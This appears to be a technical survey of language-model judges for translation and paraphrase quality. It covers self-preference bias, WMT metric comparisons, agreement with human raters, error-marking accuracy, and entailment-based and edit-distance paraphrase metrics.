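perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the ones before it. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, since it writes by choosing likely tokens. On this view, a judge that prefers its own "The dog ran outside" to a person's "The hound dashed out" would prefer the first version just as strongly if another model had written it.

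The researchers tested this on chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. They could measure perplexity for six of their eight judges. Four of the six favored predictable answers more than people did. Four also treated predictable answers much the same whether or not they had written them, as the explanation requires.

The judge with the strongest self-preference was GPT-4, whose perplexity the researchers couldn't measure. They calculated its bias as

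bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other one. The difference gives a bias score of 0.520. This probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. If its answers were always better and people had misjudged the other 278 pairs, a perfect judge would always choose GPT-4's answer and score 1.0, the highest possible bias.

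The familiarity explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if a judge favored its own text over equally predictable text by another model. It also doesn't easily explain judges that don't favor their own text even though it is predictable to them. One of the six, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly undervalued its own answers, even though they were more predictable to it and it favored predictable answers more than people did.

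Labels that say who produced the content can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements picked from a shared list, so that no model's writing style was present. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, which fits the familiarity explanation. But labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had picked it. Familiarity can't explain this effect, because the labels didn't change the content.

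Changing the style of the text reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both chat answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting isn't a practical remedy for translation, because it changes the fluency and style that the judge is supposed to score.

If familiarity is the main cause, switching to a judge from another company may not remove the bias. Models trained on similar text may assign high probability to the same wording, and they could all give a human translator's good but unusual phrasing too low a score.

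### Reducing the bias

The easiest precaution is to leave the systems' names out of the prompt. The next is to choose a judge from a different model family than the systems it compares.

A team comparing translations by GPT, Claude and Gemini may find no suitable judge that is unrelated to all three. A panel with one judge from each family then dilutes the bias. If each judge adds three points to its own family's system, each system gains one point in the panel's average and their order stays the same. But a fourth system from a family not on the panel would have a one-point disadvantage, and real judges' biases aren't equal.

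Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as the judges alone, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. More reasoning didn't help. Choosing directly between two outputs produced significantly more self-preference than scoring them separately, so a team that uses pairwise judging to break ties has more reason to use an unrelated judge.

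Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving each judge on a panel less weight when a text is very predictable to that judge. They didn't test this method, which requires access to token probabilities. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's scores. Their method requires human ratings of similar texts, and a bias estimate from chat answers could be wrong for translations.

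A team that has to use a related judge should have people rate sample outputs from the related system and at least one unrelated system, without knowing which system produced each output. Suppose the judge's average score is 88 for the related system and 85 for an unrelated one, while people's average is 80 for both. The judge's scores are 8 points too high for the related system and 5 points too high for the unrelated one, so the related system's entire 3-point lead is probably due to self-preference.

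## How closely judges agree with human raters on translation

Judges are good at telling which of two translation systems is better overall. They are much less reliable on single passages, and worse still at marking where the errors are. Much of the evidence comes from WMT's yearly evaluation task, in which teams enter automatic raters of all kinds and the organizers compare their ratings with those of people.

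The organizers of WMT 2026 titled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. Guttmann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from the 2025 data, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. A team with confidential texts can run models of that size on its own computers.

The 2026 scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones because WMT switched to the contrastive protocol, expanded from 16 language pairs to 21, and replaced references translated from scratch with edited machine translations or generated text. The 2025 judges included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, while for 2026 WMT planned to run GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash as baselines. Because stronger models have since appeared, the 2025 figures are a better guide to where judges go wrong than to how often today's best judges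 do.

### Ranking systems and scoring passages

In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automatic raters on the output of around 20 translation systems per language pair. WMT had picked source texts that a program predicted would be hard to translate, and people rated only the half whose translations differed most between systems.

The table gives results for ten of the raters on the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level figure is soft pairwise accuracy. The segment-level figure is the share of candidate pairs for the same source on which the rater and the human agree that one is better or that the two are equal. TASER prompts o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. YiSi-1 compares the candidate's meaning with the reference's. The two Sentinel metrics are built without information needed for the task, to show how well a rater can do without it.

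| Automatic rater | Uses a reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Claude 4 | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel, reads only the candidate | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |
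| Sentinel, reads only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking translation systems, but on single passages it did slightly worse than a metric that used neither the source nor a reference. Simple reference-based metrics took the top three places on single passages, which had not happened in recent years. Lavie and colleagues don't have a firm explanation, but they point out that the passages were longer, harder and fewer than before, and that the languages and translation quality varied more.

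Ties probably explain part of this. The Sentinel that reads only the source gives every candidate for that source the same score, so it is right only when the human also tied the two candidates. That suggests that people tied on about 19% of pairs. A rater that picked winners at random would be right on half of the rest, or about 40% of all pairs. Claude 4 got only 35%, which is hard to explain unless it gave many candidates identical scores. GEMBA-MQM V2, which combines ten runs and so rarely produces ties, reached 0.533 with GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model than GPT-4.1. Its prompt was also different, but for developers who need segment scores, averaging several runs is worth trying before switching to a bigger judge.

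The reference also helped TASER more with judging passages than with judging systems, raising its segment-level accuracy by 0.050 and its system-level accuracy by only 0.013. The simple metrics YiSi-1 and chrF depend heavily on having a good reference. Their system-level accuracy was 0.15 to 0.16 lower on language pairs where people had ranked the human reference well below the best systems than on pairs where the reference came first. GPT-4.1's accuracy was only 0.03 lower.

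#### How averaging hides errors on single passages

Suppose system A's translations deserve 3 points more than system B's on every passage, and the judge's score for each translation is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. Over n passages, the chance that A gets the higher average is

P = Φ(3√n / (15√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Passages | Chance that the judge ranks A above B |
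|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 500 | 99.9% |

This judge is barely better than chance on a single passage, but it almost never ranks the systems in the wrong order when it has 500 passages to compare them on.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge also gave every translation by system B 5 extra points, B would appear to lead by 2, and scoring more passages would make the judge more likely to choose the wrong system.

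### The 2025 automatic ranking and the human one

WMT's organizers warned of a bias of this kind in August 2025, when they published a ranking based on automatic metrics, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They said it might favor systems that use *re-ranking* and that the human ranking would replace it. A system that re-ranks writes several translations and keeps the one that scores highest on a metric. This inflates its score on that metric, and probably on similar ones, just as picking the draft a judge scores highest inflates the score from that judge.

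Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had dominated the automatic ranking, did worse in the human one. Lavie and colleagues later tested how much tuning to metrics had distorted the evaluation by dropping every system that might have been tuned to one, which left mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22's system-level accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756. The accuracy of the prompted judges barely changed, and GPT-4.1's went from 0.849 to 0.840.

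This favors prompted judges, but the advantage may not last. In 2025, few developers had probably tuned their systems to score well with GPT-4.1. If a team starts training its translation system on a judge's scores, that judge is likely to become a worse guide to the system's quality, as COMET did. Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

### Marking where the errors are

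In the 2025 error-marking test, every entrant used a language model. The best, a version of Gemma 3 27B trained on earlier MQM annotations, reached an average F1 of 13.5%. For 14 of the language pairs, WMT had a second set of human marks to compare with the first, and these averaged 40%. (Lavie and colleagues give 47%, but their figures for the individual language pairs don't add up to that.)

Four of those pairs inflate the human figure, because many translations into Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai and Serbian were so bad that both people highlighted nearly everything. On the other ten pairs, the second human averaged 27% and the trained Gemma model averaged 10%. On English–Japanese and English–Chinese, humans reached only 12%, and the best entrant was within four points of that.

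One team told its judge to mark only errors it was confident about and to highlight as little text as possible. These instructions were evidently not enough to make the judge cautious, since across the language pairs it had the lowest average precision of the three main entries (10%) and the highest recall (20%).

The results also depend on the standard of comparison. As the section on error lists showed, newer judges come close to a human expert when scored against marks that other experts had plenty of time to make, under a more lenient matching rule.

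For 2026, WMT changed the scoring so that a false alarm about a minor error counts a quarter as much as one about a major error. It also set a rule that turns a list of errors into a score out of 100 by subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. The rule suits the long passages in WMT's test set better than short sentences. "The dog stayed inside" would score 90 if the judge marked only "stayed inside" as a major error, although a human rater should give it about 20. As an exception, a translation with one major error covering the whole text scores 0.

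### Agreement across 70 language pairs

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple asked how well judges agree with people compared with how well people agree with each other. Their study, from October 2026, used three collections of long passages:

- An internal set of web pages in 70 language pairs, which two rounds of professional annotators had rated with MQM.
- English–German and Chinese–English translations from WMT 2023, with three rounds of MQM.
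- Translations from WMT 2025 in 14 language pairs, with two rounds of ESA. This set didn't include the speech texts.

The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, none of them a leading model at the time of publication. Each got a slightly adapted version of the human annotators' instructions. Worked examples were left out because they hadn't improved agreement.

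The researchers measured Krippendorff's alpha between the human rounds, then replaced one round at a time with the judge's scores and averaged the resulting alphas. The table counts the cases in which either the human-only alpha or this average was significantly higher than the other. For ESA, a case is one type of text in one language pair, such as English–Czech news.

| Judge | MQM, 70 pairs: judge higher | MQM: people higher | ESA, 44 cases: judge higher | ESA: people higher |
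|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 3 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 28 |

The difference between the two alphas wasn't significant in the cases missing from the table, though there may have been too few passages to detect one.

Most of Gemini's and GPT-OSS's wins over human raters on MQM came where the raters agreed poorly with each other. Twenty of Gemini's 25 wins were among the 32 language pairs without English, such as Korean–Japanese, where human agreement was lowest. On the WMT 2023 set, human raters agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with them, except on Chinese–English, where Gemini matched human agreement.

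The type of text also mattered. On literary texts, Gemini did better than people in four of 12 language pairs and worse in six. On news, it did better in one of 14 and worse in six. For English–Japanese, Gemini and Qwen exceeded human agreement on every type of text, but for English–Bhojpuri all four judges fell well short of it.

Nearly every alpha in the study, human or model, was below 0.667. On the web pages, the only exceptions were between human raters, for translations into English from Russian and from simplified and traditional Chinese. Almaghout and colleagues accept that 0.667 may be an unrealistic threshold for a task this subjective, but their figures still give little support for replacing people with a model judge when the exact score of each passage matters.

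### When matching people is weak evidence

Even when a judge agrees with human raters as closely as they agree with each other, whether it is good enough to replace them depends on how good the raters are.

Let ρ_H be a human rater's correlation with the true quality of the translations, and let ρ_J be a model judge's. If raters make independent mistakes, the correlation between two equally good people is ρ_H × ρ_H, and the correlation between a judge and a person is ρ_J × ρ_H. These are equal when ρ_J = ρ_H.

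| Correlation between two people | Each person's correlation with true quality | What a judge needs to match them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Matching human raters therefore means being about as good as one of them, which is a low standard in the last row. But if the judge shares some of the raters' mistakes, such as overrating fluent but inaccurate translations, it can match them while being worse.

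One careless annotator can also make a judge look better than people. Suppose one person rates carefully and the other rates at random, so the agreement between them is 0. If the judge's agreement is 0.5 with the first person and 0 with the second, its average is 0.25, which is higher than the agreement between the two people.

Something like this may have happened with English–Hindi and English–Thai in the Apple study. Agreement between the two human rounds was close to zero or negative, and Gemini's scores agreed far more with one round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest using judges to flag human ratings that need checking. But the round that agrees with the judge isn't necessarily the good one, because an annotator who had a language model do the work would also agree with the judge.

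Poor human ratings can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* compares WMT's ESA ratings of eight systems with new ratings of the same translations. WMT's ratings didn't distinguish seven of the eight systems from one another. The researchers' own ESA ratings divided the same systems into six distinct groups, and their more detailed protocol divided them into seven. More groups don't guarantee a more accurate ranking, but a judge that disagreed with WMT's raters about those seven systems might well have been right.

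### What judges miss

#### Minor and unusual errors

The WMT 2023 ratings also show which errors judges find. The table gives F1 scores for two people and for the best of the four judges on each row, counting any overlap between two highlights as a match.

| Error | Two people | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Any major error | 45% | 43% |
| Any minor error | 33% | 17% |
| Mistranslation | 37% | 37% |
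| Omission | 36% | 30% |
| Addition | 26% | 21% |
| Punctuation | 28% | 6% |
| Spelling | 14% | 6% |
| Untranslated text | 12% | 0% |

Language-model judges were about as good as people at finding major errors and mistranslations, but only about half as good at finding minor errors. This weakness matters more as translation improves, because the best systems now differ mainly in their minor errors.

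Almaghout and colleagues suggest that judges miss rare types of error because they have seen few examples in training. That can't be the whole reason, since judges also missed punctuation errors, which were among the more common types in this set. Judges may overlook them, as people do when reading for meaning. Because MQM gives punctuation errors so little weight, missing them matters more for editing than for ranking.

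The judges were also unreliable at locating errors. The researchers prompted them to quote the words they highlighted and give the positions of the first and last characters. In at least 80% of cases, the positions didn't match the quoted words. The researchers ignored the positions and searched for the quoted words instead, which is a sensible default for anyone who needs highlights. If the words occur more than once, the search alone can't identify the right occurrence.

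#### The wrong variety of Arabic

In the Apple study, the judges failed most clearly on English–Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing and news broadcasts, instead of Egyptian Arabic. The instructions required a score of 0 for any translation in the wrong language or variety. The human raters followed this rule, but the judges consistently gave high scores because the translations were accurate.

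Alpha between people was above 0.90 on every type of text, and alpha between judges and people was negative. These invented scores for ten translations have the same pattern:

| Translation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6, in Modern Standard Arabic | 0 each | 0 each | 85 each |
| 7 | 60 | 90 | 85 |
| 8 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| 9 | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| 10 | 90 | 60 | 85 |

Alpha is 0.93 between the two people and −0.44 between the judge and each of them. Yet the people rank the four Egyptian translations in exactly opposite orders. Their high alpha comes entirely from agreeing on which translations deserve 0, so it doesn't measure how well they rate the rest.

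Averaging over passages wouldn't correct this failure, because a system that always wrote in Modern Standard Arabic would get high scores from the judge on every passage and rank near the top. Something similar happened at WMT in 2025, where several of the systems chosen for human rating using automatic metrics wrote in the wrong language, variety or script.

#### Other languages with little training data

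Lavie and colleagues tested whether automatic raters could at least detect disasters, meaning translations that people scored below 10 out of 100. They gave each rater the cutoff score that worked best for it on the same data, which flatters all of them. The figures are F1 scores for three languages in which many translations were in the wrong language, variety or script:

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
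|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | 76% | 25% | 29% |
| Sentinel, reads only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures are less impressive than they look, because the Sentinel scored 76% without seeing any translations. When 60% of translations are disastrously bad, flagging every translation gives an F1 of 75%. Claude 4 scored barely higher than that, and GPT-4.1 only somewhat higher.

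A short program can catch some of these failures without a judge, such as the Serbian translations written in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. Telling two varieties of Arabic apart is harder. Asking the judge about the variety in a separate request may help, since it missed the rule when it was one instruction among many, but this needs testing.

For English–Maasai, Almaghout and colleagues found very low alpha among all raters, including the human ones, and attribute it to the lack of resources for the language. However, in the WMT error marks, the two human raters' highlights matched with an F1 of 93%, so they agreed almost completely about what was wrong. Alpha may also have been low because nearly all the translations were bad, leaving too little variation in the scores.

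### Finding passages that need no editing

A publisher may need only a list of translations that can go out unedited, not a precise score. On the WMT 2025 ratings, two people identified error-free passages with an F1 of 47%, while the four judges in the Apple study ranged from 5% to 37%. On the WMT 2023 ratings, which used the more detailed MQM protocol, the people scored 10% and Qwen3.5 scored 15%. In a passage of several paragraphs, one person will nearly always find some small flaw that another doesn't.

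WMT made this a separate test in 2026. It measures success with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which compares two sets of yes-or-no labels:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of passages that the judge correctly labeled error-free and faulty, respectively. FP is the number of faulty passages it labeled error-free, and FN is the number of error-free passages it labeled faulty. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and random labels score about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. If 90% of passages were error-free, a judge that approved everything would be 90% accurate, but its MCC would be 0 by convention.

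Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a deliberately simple entry. GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, scores each passage without listing errors, and a program labels passages that score above a cutoff as error-free. To save money, they put up to 20 passages from the same translation system in each request, so one score could influence the next, as happens when a judge scores several aspects in one answer.

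The cutoff was hard to choose because Garland and Berger had older ESA ratings to tune on but none from the new contrastive protocol, under which people might be stricter or more lenient. So they looked for a prompt whose MCC stayed nearly level over a wide range of cutoffs, even if another prompt had a slightly higher peak. A publisher with ratings of its own translations can use those to set the cutoff instead.

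## Judging paraphrases

A paraphrase judge reads a source and a candidate in the same language, so it can check the candidate's meaning directly against the source. This makes the task easier than judging a translation, but a candidate that copies the source creates a new problem. Copying is clearly a failure in translation, whereas in paraphrasing it preserves the meaning perfectly without rewording anything.

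Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, therefore use two criteria: a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the wording. Here are four candidates for "The dog did not eat its dinner last night," with the scores from 1 to 5 that a careful rater might give them:

| Candidate | Meaning | Change of wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog did not eat its dinner last night. | 5 | 1 | 3 |
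| Last night, the dog left its evening meal untouched. | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Last night, the dog ate its evening meal. | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| The dog skipped a meal. | 3 | 5 | 4 |

When the scores for meaning and wording are averaged, the copy of the source ties with a sentence that means the opposite, and a loose summary beats both. Scoring only meaning doesn't help, because the copy then ties with the good paraphrase. With separate scores, a program can reject every candidate that scores below 4 for meaning and then choose among the rest by wording.

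If the judge gives both scores in one answer, the first may influence the second, as with any other pair of aspects. Using a program to measure the change in wording can avoid this.

### What counts as the same meaning

One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, count two sentences as paraphrases only if each entails the other. "The dog did not eat its dinner last night" entails "The dog skipped a meal," but the second sentence doesn't entail the first, because the dog may have skipped breakfast instead. The two sentences are therefore not paraphrases.

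A judge that checks only whether the source entails the candidate will miss omissions. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) uses this one-way rule to detect invented content. If the source is "it is cold and wet," the rule rejects "it is cold and windy" but accepts "it is cold."

These pairs are harder to judge:

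| Source | Candidate | Source entails candidate? | Candidate entails source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog ate three sausages. | The dog ate two sausages. | Only if "two" means "at least two" | No |
| Not all the dogs barked. | None of the dogs barked. | No | Yes |
| The dog ran outside. | The animal ran outside. | Yes | No |
| The dog ran outside. | The poodle ran outside. | No | Yes |
| Your dog has died. | Your dog has croaked. | Yes | Yes |

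The two-way rule rejects the first four candidates. This may be too strict for "the animal," which loses no information if readers already know which animal is meant. The rule accepts the last candidate, even though its tone is wrong for a message from a vet to the dog's owner, because entailment doesn't cover tone. A developer who cares about tone needs to score it separately.

Questions are neither true nor false, so entailment doesn't apply to them directly. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which rewords test questions to see whether models still answer them correctly, uses a practical definition instead. A reworded question is equivalent if it has the same correct answer as the original and keeps all the information needed to find it. Even tiny edits can break this rule, such as deleting "of" or "to" from a question about quantities.

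For statements, a prompt can ask about each direction separately:

```
1. If the source is true, must the candidate be true? (yes or no)
2. If the candidate is true, must the source be true? (yes or no)
```

A "no" to question 1 suggests that the candidate has added or changed something. A "yes" to question 1 and a "no" to question 2 suggest that it has left something out. The questions' wording needs testing like any other prompt, but the answers are more useful to an editor than a similarity score of 3.

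### Similar words and similar meanings

Before prompted judges, developers mostly relied on programs that compared words or learned from labeled pairs. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) showed how badly such programs could fail on pairs like "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but describe opposite journeys. The researchers made these pairs by swapping words within real sentences. They also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly produced true paraphrases, so a program couldn't do well by rejecting every pair.

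Five people judged each PAWS pair. BERT, a language model trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, was over 90% accurate on ordinary Quora pairs but only 33% accurate on PAWS pairs. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85%. Researchers still use PAWS, for example in *Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026).

People found most PAWS pairs easy to judge, taking about 24 seconds per judgment and usually agreeing. One exception was a pair of questions about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, with the centuries swapped in the second question. Three of the five raters said the questions weren't paraphrases. Both are about the same difference, but each seems to ask for an explanation of a different century's music.

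Nighojkar and Licato built the opposite test, using sentence pairs that share a meaning but as few words as possible. They paid people up to a dollar per sentence to write them, and only 53% of attempts succeeded. They used an entailment model to check whether the meanings matched, so some of the failures may be the model's mistakes. A developer testing a judge should include both kinds of pair, since a judge that relies on shared words will wrongly accept the PAWS pairs and reject these.

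#### ParaScore

Shen and colleagues found a related weakness in metrics that compare meanings. These metrics give very high scores to a candidate that simply copies the source. Their own metric, ParaScore, adds a term for the change of wording. In its reference-free form,

score = similarity(source, candidate) + ω · D

D = d(γ + 1)/γ − 1 if d ≤ γ, and D = γ if d > γ

Here d is the *edit distance*, which is 0 for a copy and approaches 1 for a complete rewrite. The weight ω sets how much the wording counts, and γ is a threshold of 0.35. D is −1 for a copy, rises to 0.35 at the threshold and stays there, so a candidate gains nothing from further rewording.

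The threshold is based on human ratings. Shen and colleagues compared pairs of candidates that were about equally close to the source in meaning. When at least one candidate had an edit distance of 0.35 or less, the difference in distance correlated with the difference in human scores at about 0.65. When both were above 0.35, the correlation was close to zero. People preferred more change in wording only up to that point.

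On the original English Twitter test set, the extra term made almost no difference. The Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.492 for reference-free ParaScore and 0.491 for the similarity metric it builds on. The researchers then added copies of the source sentences as candidates, each with a score of 0. The similarity metric's correlation fell to 0.316, while ParaScore's was 0.496. This shows that ParaScore catches copies, but not that it is better at judging real paraphrases. *AutoMetrics* (2025) still includes the reference-free version in its collection of metrics.

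The study also tested whether a paraphrase metric needs a reference. Most metrics agreed better with people when they compared the candidate with the source rather than with a reference paraphrase. But the full version of ParaScore, which uses either the source or the reference, whichever is closer to the candidate, did better than the reference-free version. So a reference paraphrase can help by providing a second acceptable wording, even though the source already supplies the meaning.

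### Tests of judges against human labels

Researchers have far less human-checked evidence for paraphrase than for translation. WMT collected human ratings for 16 language pairs in 2025 alone, and the Apple study of translation judges covered 70. Most of the paraphrase tests below cover only a few hundred items, mainly in English, and several were side checks in research on something else. None of the tests compared a judge with separate human scores for meaning and for change of wording.

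In one of the more direct tests, Gogoulou and colleagues gave a model a source and two paraphrases and asked it to pick the one with invented or contradictory content, such as a changed number, date or tense, or an added or missing negation. The test had 119 items in English and 119 in Swedish. The model could answer only with a label for one of the paraphrases. The table gives the average F1 over six English prompts, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The entailment model is a much smaller program trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and it needs no prompt.

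| Model | English | Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 (0.69–0.94) | 0.76 (0.62–0.86) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) | 0.83 (0.79–0.86) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 (0.35–0.87) | 0.52 (0.49–0.58) |

The small entailment model did better on average than every prompted model. On translations, where the two texts are in different languages, it did worse than one of the larger prompted models in three of four language directions.

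The wording of the question also mattered. On English, Llama 3 8B scored 0.35 when asked which paraphrase was "a hallucination" and 0.87 when asked which one "supports" the source. A developer using a small model should probably describe the fault without technical terms.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and a more recent comparison favored the language model instead. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was right on 98% of 400 hand-labeled items, compared with 85% for an entailment model. The sentences were fairly short, and the study used different entailment models, so the two results don't directly conflict. Entailment models are still worth trying as a first check on meaning because they take little compute.

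#### When nearly every paraphrase is good

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase test questions and then rate its own paraphrases from 1 to 5. Three AI experts also rated them. GPT-4o's score matched the experts' rounded average 83.3% of the time, but about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room for disagreement.

The Spearman correlation was only 0.447. This may understate the agreement, because small disagreements between 4 and 5 have a large effect when almost all the scores are that high. The experts also rated some deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to keep the low end of the scale in use. A larger share would have better tested whether the judge can find bad paraphrases.

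*German4All* (2025) asked a judge more specific questions about more than 130,000 German paraphrases written at five levels of difficulty. People had answered the same questions about a small sample. The judge's scores for added information correlated significantly with the hallucinations people had marked. A significant correlation can still be weak, but a question about added information is more useful than one about overall quality because it checks whether the original entails the paraphrase.

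Some researchers use judges only as a filter. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), five annotators checked about 1,250 question-paraphrase pairs. A stricter version of the filter keeps a paraphrase only if judges such as GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 all accept it. This suits projects that can easily generate more paraphrases to replace any good ones the filter discards. The stricter filter still doesn't protect against a mistake that all the judges make.

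### PTEB: similarity and edit distance

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) paraphrased the texts in existing benchmarks to test whether text embedding models can handle new wording. They needed a paraphrasing model that would change the wording a lot and the meaning very little, so they measured the two separately. A language model judge rated similarity in meaning from 0.0 to 5.0, answering with only a number. A program measured the change in wording by counting the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer text. This measure is called normalized edit distance.

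These are the results for three models that wrote paraphrases, with Gemma as the judge:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Similarity | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.39 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.26 | 0.81 |

Frank and Afli chose Gemma because it changed the wording most and was the fastest, even though it came last on similarity. If they had judged by similarity alone, they would have chosen GPT-OSS, which made the smallest changes.

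Edit distance can identify a copy, but it is only a rough measure of rewording. Moving "last night" to the front of "The dog did not eat its dinner last night" takes two deletions and two insertions, so the distance is 4/9, or 0.44, although every word is the same. The good paraphrase in the first table and the one that drops the negation both have a distance of 0.89, so meaning has to be checked separately.

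#### How they checked the judge

Frank and Afli tested the judge on nine English datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Gemma-3-27B's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings, and the 12-billion-parameter version did almost as well. The 4-billion version reached 0.73 and the 1-billion version only 0.33. Averaged over Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen, the correlation was at least 0.80 for texts under ten words and 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more.

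These datasets include unrelated pairs, which are easy to rank below close ones. A paraphrase judge mostly has to tell nearly identical meanings apart, so 0.83 may overstate how well it does that. Similarity also isn't equivalence. A sentence and its negation are about the same thing, so a judge could reasonably call them "somewhat similar," which means a score of 2.1 to 3.0 in this prompt.

Because Gemma had both written and judged the chosen paraphrases, Frank and Afli had three other models rate them. GPT-OSS gave them an average of 4.68, Qwen 4.52 and Mistral Small 4.22. Gemma's own average of 4.26 was therefore not unusually high, but it could still reflect self-preference if Gemma is a strict judge. Testing this would require the other judges to rate the paraphrases by GPT-OSS and Qwen too. However, Gemma had scored both models' paraphrases above its own, so self-preference can't explain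 why its paraphrases were chosen.

People rated 50 pairs containing Gemma's paraphrases in each of eight languages other than English. The average rating was 4.05 out of 5, with language averages ranging from 3.34 for Hausa to 4.43 for Arabic, and 13% of the Hausa pairs got a 0. These ratings show how well Gemma writes paraphrases but not how well it judges them, because Frank and Afli report no judge scores for the same pairs. They had no human ratings of the English paraphrases.

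### M-GATE: comparing English with English

M-GATE, the round-trip benchmark from the section on self-preference, also depends on paraphrase judgments. Its three judges compare an English sentence with the result of translating it into another language and back. They score only the meaning, so a verbatim copy gets full marks.

Burkert and colleagues have the judge compare two English texts because judges are less reliable in languages with little training data. This comparison also needs no reference translation.

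For most of the 100 source sentences, the prompt includes a note on what a paraphrase must preserve. In one example, the speaker says "I'm not saying he lied" but adds that the man's figures don't quite agree with the source documents. A version that says the figures "just don't match" should score only 3, because it loses the hint of dishonesty. Two-way entailment could easily miss this loss, since the original sentence implies dishonesty without stating it.

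#### The human check

Three professional linguists rated 300 round-trip translations through 12 languages, using the same scale and notes as the three model judges. Neither group saw the intermediate translation. The judges' average ratings correlated with the linguists' at 0.78, and the correlation was the same for the languages with the least training data. The judges were 0.21 points stricter on average.

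The sample contained equal numbers of round trips from four score bands, though in practice most round trips score near the top. A wider spread of quality usually makes a high correlation easier to reach, although Burkert and colleagues call this sampling a more stringent test.

The judges agreed with each other more than the linguists did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 compared with 0.69), but higher agreement doesn't make them more accurate. Three judges that all overlooked the word "not" would agree perfectly that "The dog ate its evening meal" is a good paraphrase of the source in the first table.

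The correlations between individual raters suggest that the judges do share some errors or preferences:

| Raters compared | Average Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.83 |
| Two linguists | 0.71 |
| One judge and one linguist | about 0.65 |

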